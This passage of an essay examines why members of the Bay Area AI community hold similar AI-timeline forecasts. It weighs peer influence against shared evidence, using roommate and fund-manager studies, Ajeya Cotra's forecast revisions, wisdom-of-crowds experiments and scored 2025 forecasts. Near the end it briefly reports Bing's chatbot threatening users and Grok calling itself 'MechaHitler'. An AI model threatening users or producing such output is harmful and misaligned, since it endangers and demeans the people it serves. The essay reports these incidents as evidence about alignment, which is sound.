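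Even that comparison exaggerates the roommate's effect. A student already on the far left can only move right, which is towards any roommate with different politics. The test that allowed for starting positions is therefore better evidence than the simple percentages. The assignment also wasn't perfectly random, because the universities considered preferences such as room type, location and smoking.

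Over the same year, the share of all students who called themselves liberal or far left fell from 47% to 44%. Something that affected the whole sample may have caused this. Without random assignment, researchers could easily have mistaken part of such a shift for students influencing each other.

Pietryka and Gomez used official records to study voting rather than ideology. In 63% of their 225 assigned pairs, both students voted or both stayed home in the 2016 election, seven percentage points more than when the researchers shuffled students into random pairs (p = 0.04). But the students had chosen their own buildings and room types. When the researchers shuffled students only within the same sex, building and room type, the gap fell to three points and was no longer significant (p = 0.12). In the 2018 election, the gap on this stricter comparison was five points (p = 0.04).

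They also looked at how the roommates' parents had voted in earlier years, which no roommate could have affected. The parents' voting was no more alike than chance would predict, which is good evidence that the university hadn't accidentally paired students from similar political backgrounds.

Some opinions seem to move less than others. In an earlier study of randomly assigned roommates, David Nickerson asked students a wide variety of questions and found that the pairing had significantly changed their answers to only two political ones. The best predictor of a student's opinion at the end of the year was their opinion at the beginning.

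### Neighbours who manage money

Fund managers resemble AI forecasters more than students do, because they are older and are paid to predict the future. *Thy Neighbor's Portfolio* (Hong, Kubik and Stein, 2005) found that managers were more likely to buy a stock if other managers in the same city were buying it. The managers may have been talking to one another, but they may also have read the same local newspapers or met the same visiting executives.

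Pool, Stoffman and Yonker (2015), in *The People in Your Neighborhood*, separated these explanations by comparing fund managers within the same city. They found managers' home addresses in public records and counted two managers as neighbours only if they lived very close to each other. Neighbours' funds had 12% more overlap in their holdings than funds whose managers lived elsewhere in the city, after allowing for investment style and for whether the same company ran both funds. For funds with a single manager, the figure was 28%.

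These percentages are relative. If two ordinary funds in a city had 10% of their holdings in common, two single-manager funds run by neighbours would have 12.8% in common. The effect of knowing another manager is probably larger than the measured effect of living nearby, because many neighbours never meet. Pool and colleagues point out that it would be twice as large if only half of the neighbours knew each other.

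They also report in LSE Business Review that, in their sample of just over 2,000 managers between 1996 and 2010, portfolios became more alike only after the managers became neighbours. This is the order we would expect if neighbours influenced each other. Managers also earned more on trades they shared with neighbours than on their other trades, so at least some of them were probably exchanging useful information.

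The timing makes long-standing preferences an unlikely explanation, but the managers did choose where to live, and a new preference could have led to both the move and the trades. Someone who has just become enthusiastic about technology companies, for example, might move to a district full of technology investors and buy the same shares as they do without ever speaking to them.

### From dormitories to group houses

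One difference between Berkeley housemates and assigned roommates is that the housemates choose each other. People who choose each other tend to agree more at the start, so their views have less room to converge. Two housemates with AI timelines of 2030 and 2032, for example, can move at most two years closer together.

They are also closer friends than most assigned roommates. *Understanding the role of depressive symptoms in academic outcomes* describes research on roommates who hadn't known each other before college, which found that heavy drinking spread more between those who considered themselves best friends than between those who weren't friends. *Heterogeneous peer effects of college roommates on academic performance* found that similarity in grades tended to grow the longer students lived together. Its 5,272 students kept the same roommates until they graduated, while Strother's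 study lasted only one academic year. Housemates who pick each other and stay together for years may therefore influence each other more, for any given gap between their views.

Beliefs about AI timelines are also probably easier to shift than party politics. Many students arrive with political loyalties learned from their parents, and they have no particular reason to think a roommate knows more about politics than they do. An AI researcher may revise a timeline several times a year and may live with someone who has better information.

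The fund managers resemble the community more closely because they chose where to live and informally exchange professional opinions about the future. But market prices soon show whether their predictions were right, and a manager who copies bad ideas loses money. People who share a mistaken forecast about AI in 2035 may not learn for years that it is wrong.

In the study of fund managers, the extra overlap between neighbours' funds was about half that between funds whose managers ran another fund together. Colleagues may affect one another's views more than neighbours do, although people who run a fund together also have formal reasons to make the same investments. The study didn't measure the effect when neighbours are also colleagues, as is common in Berkeley.

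Influence of the size found in these studies would be hard to detect in such a small community. With 225 pairs, chance typically moves the rate of agreement by about three percentage points, which is why Pietryka and Gomez could only just detect a seven-point gap. With 50 pairs, chance typically moves it by about seven points, so a gap of that size could not be distinguished from chance. A survey of Berkeley houses that found no influence would therefore be weak evidence that there was none.

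Selection can also preserve a change that influence began. In the 1930s the psychologist Theodore Newcomb studied women at Bennington College in Vermont, many from conservative families, who became more liberal during college. Most were still liberal decades later, partly because many had chosen to live in liberal communities. Those who returned to their home towns were more likely to go back to their earlier politics. Similarly, a CFAR participant who came to worry about AI at a workshop and then moved to Berkeley might have stayed worried partly because of the community there.

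### Why did Ajeya Cotra shorten her timelines?

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report estimated how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect at least as large as the industrial revolution, and when someone could afford that much. Her median date was about 2050. Two years later, she changed the forecast and explained why in unusual detail.

Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gives a median of about 2040 for transformative AI and raises her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her odds rose from 0.18 to 0.54, so what she had learned or worked out in those two years had to be about three times as likely if transformative AI was coming by 2036 as if it wasn't.

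She gave several technical reasons:

- She had lowered the bar. She used to think that transformative AI would have to do almost everything a remote worker can do, but now thought it might be enough to automate most of AI research, which would then speed up everything else.
- She no longer thought that the first transformative systems would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do.
- She had underestimated how much computing power a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten.
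- Existing methods had kept improving as developers used more computing power, and progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters predicted.

The correction to computing prices is the easiest to check. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay by Scott Alexander, Cotra expected the effective computing power available for training AI to grow about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold error would shift her forecast by a little under two years. The shift would be larger in later years, when spending grows more slowly in her model. But most of the ten-year change probably came from the other reasons, which depended more on judgment.

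Friends and colleagues helped her make that judgment. She thanked Paul Christiano and others for discussions about lowering the bar, and Daniel Kokotajlo and others for discussions about how AI might learn. She attributed her changes largely to thinking more and talking to people, not to events in the world. Even her own account doesn't fit a purely common-cause explanation, because she got the arguments partly from people she knew.

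Being persuaded by a friend's argument is different from social pressure, because a good argument should also convince a stranger who reads it, while social pressure should affect only people who want the friend's approval. Cotra described social pressure too. Most of her social group already had a gut belief in short timelines, and for two years she had constantly heard that hers were too long. She rarely heard that they were too short, although she thought almost everyone else in the world, including economists and machine learning researchers, would have said so. She guessed that her new median might be close to that of the people she spent most time with.

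She also described an opposing incentive to change her mind slowly, because a big change would make her original forecast look less reasonable. Admitting to both biases makes her account more credible, but it doesn't show how large either was.

### The argument over the 2020 forecast

Much of the later argument is about why the original forecast was so late. Alexander mainly blames Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the later estimate was about 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors, the forecast had effective computing power growing about 3.6-fold a year instead of 10.7-fold. A ten-billion-fold increase would take 18 years at the slower rate and fewer than ten at the faster one. When another researcher put the newer figures into an updated version of Cotra's model, it predicted human-level AI in 2030.

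A commenter on the essay suggested instead that social pressures had more or less settled the answer in advance. If Cotra had used a higher figure for algorithms, she might have adjusted something else until the date looked reasonable. The commenter described this as the motivated reasoning that most people do most of the time, not as deception. As evidence, they pointed out that Cotra's later forecast had moved in the same direction as opinion around her, and that she made the change before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT could not have caused it.

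Alexander replied that looking into the details had made him less inclined to believe this. He said the study Cotra relied on was the only one of its kind he knew of at the time, so she had little room to choose a more convenient figure. The commenter answered that in 2022 Cotra had found about five other ways to shorten her timelines, and could have used any of them in 2020.

The figure for algorithms also involved more judgment than Alexander's reply suggests. The study found that the computing power needed for one image-recognition task had halved every 16 months. Cotra deliberately assumed slower progress, with algorithms becoming twice as efficient every two and a half years. She argued that researchers improve faster on narrow, well-defined tests than on something as broad as transformative AI. Her reason was sensible, but someone else could have found equally sensible reasons to assume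 faster progress.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disagrees with Alexander about where the main error was. It argues that the hard part was estimating how much computing power human-level AI would need, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong.

Kokotajlo recalls going through her spreadsheet at the time, changing each number to what he thought was right, and getting a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same method could produce either 2030 or 2050, forecasters didn't admit that their intuitions came before the numbers. Kokotajlo thought the model had changed his own intuitions, but said it was hard to attribute exactly.

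The commenter who proposed the social-pressure explanation conceded that it was "worryingly difficult to properly falsify". Forecasting a distant date in 2020 could reflect pressure to sound respectable, and forecasting a nearer one in 2022 could reflect pressure from friends with short timelines. Keeping the same forecast throughout could reflect a wish to protect one's reputation. Because social pressure could account for any of these forecasts, the forecasts people actually made are not evidence for it.

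The technical explanation is flexible too, because a model with many uncertain inputs can justify many dates. It is still better supported, since Cotra's reasons were specific and public, and readers could check some of them. Those reasons probably explain much of the change. But the timing of the change fits both explanations, and so does its direction, since her friends' short timelines and the technical evidence both favored earlier dates. Shorter timelines now look more accurate, but that doesn't show which explanation is right, because people can also adopt correct beliefs from their friends.

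It would have helped to know what Cotra would have forecast if she had read the same arguments from strangers, and how much people outside her circle changed their views after reading them.

### Dated forecasts and dated ties

Some forecasters already publish half of the necessary data. The AI Futures Project says in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) that it intends to revise its forecasts regularly as new evidence and analysis come in. One of the forecasters behind its *AI 2027* scenario has listed their median dates with reasons: 2032 in December 2024, 2031 in April 2025 and, after corrections to the timelines model, 2033 in July 2025. Moving a date later because of a model error is easier to explain by evidence than by a fashion for short timelines, although the forecaster's friends may also have been changing their minds.

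The available data lack a record of when each tie between two people began and ended. The record should also include how the tie began, because someone who took the only free room in a house had less choice of housemates than someone who founded the house with friends. Forecasts would need to use a fixed milestone, and people would have to give their independent impression separately from their final view. Recording when each person first saw an important AI result would help identify common causes of their beliefs.

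With both records, a researcher could check whether housemates' forecasts began to converge before or after they moved in together. The most useful comparison would be with pairs who will live together next year but haven't yet had much contact. They have already selected each other, or are likely to, so their similarity estimates the effect of selection alone. If current housemates agreed no more than these future housemates, living together would have added little. If current housemates agreed much more, and former housemates' forecasts gradually diverged again, influence would be the most natural explanation.

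Each new AI release would allow another test. If unconnected people who saw the release changed their forecasts as much as close friends did, the release probably caused the changes. If friends of the first people to react changed their forecasts more than other people who had seen the same release, some of the change probably spread between friends.

Pairs who were already growing more alike might be more likely to move in together. Dates can't completely rule that out, but random assignment can. Few adults would let a researcher choose their housemates, but shared offices could assign desks by lottery, and fellowship programmes that provide housing could assign rooms the same way. If the organisers collected private forecasts before the lottery and again six months later, they could measure how much people's views moved towards those of neighbours they hadn't chosen.

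## How much agreement among connected people is worth

If ten people in Berkeley give similar dates for advanced AI, a listener usually can't find out why they agree. But how much their agreement is worth as evidence depends mainly on how likely they are to be wrong in the same direction. Friendship, selection and a shared reading list can all lead many people to the same mistake.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that several sources with related errors are worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limit on that number tends to be "remarkably low". A follow-up, *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), examines what one more expert adds.

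### The effective number of opinions

Suppose n people's errors all have the same variance, σ², and any two people's errors have correlation r.

1. The variance of the sum of their errors is the total of n variances, each σ², and n(n − 1) covariances, each rσ².
2. An average is the sum divided by n, so its variance is that total divided by n². This comes to σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n.
3. The average of k independent people's errors has variance σ² ÷ k. Setting the two variances equal and solving for k gives:

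effective number of opinions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation between errors | 5 people | 10 people | 100 people | Limit (1 ÷ r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If group members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, asking 90 more members after the first ten adds less than a fifth of an independent opinion. Asking one equally accurate outsider with unrelated errors instead adds a full independent opinion, if the listener gives the outsider about 35% of the weight. A plain average of all eleven people is worth only 2.2 independent opinions because it gives the outsider too little weight.

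The formula applies to averages of numbers, such as dates or probabilities, but not to majority votes. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (McCaul, 2026) explains that adding more independent answers makes an average more precise, but makes a small bias more likely to decide a majority vote. If each of 10,001 independent people has a 51% chance of favouring a pause in AI development, a majority will favour a pause about 98% of the time, even though the typical person is almost undecided.

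### Errors, not opinions

The r in the formula is the correlation between people's errors, which a survey of their opinions can't reveal. Ten accountants who add up the same column correctly all agree, and none has made an error. Ten friends who all say 2033 may also be right, but if the true date is 2045, they have all made the same 12-year error. Their survey answers would be the same in either case.

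Each person's error has a part that everyone shares and a part of their own. If the shared part has a standard deviation of eight years and the personal part four, the correlation between errors is 0.8 (64 ÷ 80), and a hundred people's opinions are worth about as much as 1.25 independent ones. A survey would show only how much people differ from one another, so it would reveal the spread of the personal part but not the larger error they share.

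The employer correlations from the 2021 survey therefore shouldn't be used in the formula. The 0.60 correlation comes from comparing colleagues' answers with other people's answers, not with the truth, which nobody knows yet. The correlation is near zero when MIRI is excluded, but that doesn't show that the other 22 people are independent, since all four of their organisations could be wrong by the same amount.

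Even strangers' forecasting errors are correlated, because a war or an unexpected breakthrough would upset forecasts in Berkeley and Beijing alike. Larger crowds don't solve this problem. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, points out that as a crowd grows, its average approaches the crowd's typical bias, not necessarily the truth.

To estimate r, researchers need many questions with known answers, so they can check whether people make errors in the same direction on the same questions.

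### Does talking make a group less accurate?

In a laboratory experiment reported in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked them six questions about Swiss geography and crime. Each student sat in a cubicle and answered every question five times. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average answer, everyone's individual answers or nothing, depending on the question. They earned up to 1.40 Swiss francs for each answer close to the truth and nothing for agreeing with one another.

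When students saw other people's answers, they became more confident and their answers moved much closer together, but the group's typical answer didn't become significantly more accurate. The truth also tended to end up further from the middle of the group's answers, so an observer had to widen the range by about one person's answer at each end to include it.

The individual students still benefited from the exchange. The average squared error of a group's members equals the squared error of their average answer plus the variance of their answers, so if the variance falls and the average answer is no worse, the members must be more accurate on average. Becker reports that a later re-analysis of the Zurich data confirmed this. But an outsider who took the students' new agreement as confirmation of their answers would have been misled.

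Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola published a larger experiment in 2017. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar or the percentage of people in a photograph who were wearing hats. They put some participants in networks of 40 where everyone had the same number of contacts, and others in networks of the same size with a hub, a randomly chosen person who had far more contacts. After a first guess, participants in both kinds of network saw the average of their contacts' guesses and revised their own, twice. A control group could revise their guesses without seeing anyone else's.

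| Network | Change in the error of the group's mean | Change in the error of the group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally connected | −10% | −12% |
| Hub's first guess pulled towards the truth | −43% | −48% |
| Hub's first guess pulled away from the truth | +19% | +32% |
| No contact | No significant change | No significant change |

In the equal networks, the spread of answers fell by 43%, much as in Zurich, but this time the group became more accurate. People whose first guesses were better tended to change them less, so they pulled the others towards the truth. Becker's simulations suggest that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect such an improvement.

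In the networks with a hub, the first guess of the person at the hub largely decided the outcome. The gap between that guess and the group's average correlated at 0.92 with how far the average then moved. Across all questions, talking did not reliably help or harm these groups. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralization the key network property governing the wisdom of crowds.

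A hub can greatly reduce the effective number of opinions. In the earlier group of 100, one person, the hub, has three ties to each of the others. If each pair of the others also has one tie and all 100 start with independent opinions, the consensus they reach by averaging is worth about 97 independent opinions. If the other 99 listen only to themselves and the hub, it is worth about five.

Many of the Bay Area forecasters who deferred to Ajeya Cotra in 2022 did so because she had spent years studying AI timelines. That made them more likely to have chosen a reliable forecaster, but their agreement with her added little evidence to what she had already said.

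Other research helps explain why experiments have produced conflicting results. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) presents a mathematical model in which the benefit of social influence depends on the group's initial diversity and accuracy. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* also links the conflicting results to people's first guesses. The type of question also matters. Becker notes that in models of yes-or-no beliefs, the effect of influence depends on which side starts with the majority. Guesses about a jar of sweets are therefore a poor guide to whether people should join an AI company or campaign for a pause.

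Becker's second experiment, on financial forecasts, is a closer comparison for AI timelines. Individuals became more accurate when they saw others' forecasts, but the group's average didn't noticeably improve. Becker couldn't rule out an effect too small to detect.

### What close ties add

People in these experiments exchanged numbers with strangers and gave no reasons. Housemates can explain which assumption matters most, show each other the data and describe a failed experiment that nobody wrote up. This could improve each person's forecasts while making their errors more alike.

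Suppose ten people's AI timelines each have a typical error of ten years, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2. Together they are worth about 3.6 independent opinions, and their average has a typical error of 5.3 years. After they share evidence for a year, each person's typical error falls to seven years, but the correlation rises to 0.6.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error of one person | 10 years | 7 years |
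| Effective number of opinions | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Typical error of the average | 5.3 years | 5.6 years |

The effective number has more than halved, but the average is barely worse, because each opinion is now more accurate. A student who can consult only one of the ten is much better off than before. If the year had cut each person's error to six years, the average would have improved too, to 4.8 years. So you can't tell from the effective number alone whether a community would forecast better if its members talked less.

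People who spend time together can hear each other's detailed arguments and still judge them independently. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, describes a meeting in Berkeley at which Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland explained the models behind *AI 2027*. The FutureSearch forecasters studied and adapted the models, but concluded that superhuman coding would take longer to arrive because they expected research bottlenecks, commercial pressures and government intervention to slow it down.

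During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and a third *AI 2027* author moved towards FutureSearch's later dates. In early 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved back towards earlier dates, and the FutureSearch forecasters now think that many of the scenario's predictions look "scarily close" to reality. Social pressure that always favoured short timelines wouldn't explain the move to later dates, but colleagues who revise their forecasts together aren't independent, whichever way they move.

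### How the forecasts for 2025 turned out

The best test of the community's typical views is a survey of 421 people who forecast AI progress to the end of 2025. AI Digest ran the survey, and Epoch AI scored the forecasts in a post written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Half of the forecasters expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Most found the survey through social media or a newsletter, so they share many of the community's opinions but don't necessarily live or work with its members.

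| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research, where human experts score 1 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing software problems | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: computer security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
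| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on most of the technical tests. They expected faster progress than almost anyone else, but they underestimated revenue by nearly half. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did.

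Some of them also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. About 87% of the ranges for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified contained the answer, but only 58% of those for revenue did.

The larger misses show that forecasters shared errors. If a typical person missed by 20 points on Cybench and all 345 respondents erred independently, the median should have missed by only one or two points, but it missed by 20. Epoch AI found a likely reason in the explanations some forecasters gave. Many thought companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. The forecasters may have heard this argument from one another, or each may have thought of it alone.

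The survey itself caused part of the revenue error. It gave all of its hundreds of forecasters, whether or not they knew each other, a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. A more current total was about $6.4 billion. If forecasters had expected the same growth from the newer figure, the median would have been about $22 billion, so the old figure accounts for roughly 40% of the miss.

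People who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally good at predicting AI's scores on the technical tests. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Someone can expect AI to master these tests quickly and still think it will take decades to replace human workers, so a good record of predicting next year's scores is weak evidence about whose timeline is right.

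The *AI 2027* scenario has a more mixed record for the same year. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) finds that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted, while most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. The figure is 75% when each prediction is counted separately instead of averaged by category. The project was grading itself, but it published its calculations and reported that its timelines had grown longer over 2025.

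### Faster progress in 2026

Progress in 2026 has been faster than some of these forecasters expected. Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, made new predictions in January. Within weeks, she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. In August, in *hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she reviewed ten other predictions and judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

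Cotra had given AI about an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and several systems got a perfect score. She had given it only a 20% chance of writing a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue, and thought it had met that standard in spirit by August. She had also given it a 20% chance of planning a wedding without human help, which was still far off. She warned that she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which favours AI. She also mentioned that several people whose views she respected had told her in January that her predictions were probably somewhat too optimistic about AI. Her forecasts would have been worse if she had deferred to them.

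Other bold forecasts are behind schedule or undecided. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AI would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. *situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) treats that prediction as undecided and finds AI revenue well behind his projection.

People outside the community have changed their minds too. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that between mid-2025 and spring 2026, a panel that includes superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, raised its expectations of how much AI will have affected the world by 2040. A change across such a broad panel is more likely to come from shared evidence than from conversations within the Bay Area community.

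### Were short timelines a product of incentives?

In 2019 Jessica Taylor argued that incentives were making AI timelines too short. Progress up to December 2026 is strong evidence that they weren't too short. The people she had disagreed with in 2017 expected human-level AI between 2022 and 2032. It didn't arrive in the first part of that period, but by August 2026 AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics with results that formal proof checkers verified, and AI has kept advancing since. A date around 2032 now looks much more reasonable than the mid-century dates that were respectable in 2019.

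It is harder to tell whether incentives helped produce those short timelines. A belief that came only from incentives would need some luck to be accurate, so accuracy is some sign that people followed the evidence. Suppose someone who followed the evidence in 2019 had a 60% chance of making a forecast that looks good today, and someone who followed incentives had a 30% chance. The forecast's success then doubles the odds that the person who made it followed the evidence.

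If a hundred friends took the forecast from the same person, as people did with Demis Hassabis's prediction in 2018, the odds still only double, because the hundred successes count as one. Incentives may also have pushed some people to make an accurate forecast that they would otherwise have avoided out of caution.

None of these results tests the community's views on alignment difficulty. A person can correctly predict how fast AI will improve and still be wrong about whether its makers can control it. The closest thing to a scored forecast about alignment is in *AI 2027*, which predicted that by late 2025 there would be no more incidents as extreme as Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatening users in 2023. The AI Futures Project lists one possible counterexample, from July 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". Users had partly prompted it, so the project wasn't sure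 whether it counted. Even a clear result would have applied to the chatbots of 2025, while the dispute over alignment difficulty is mostly about far more capable systems.
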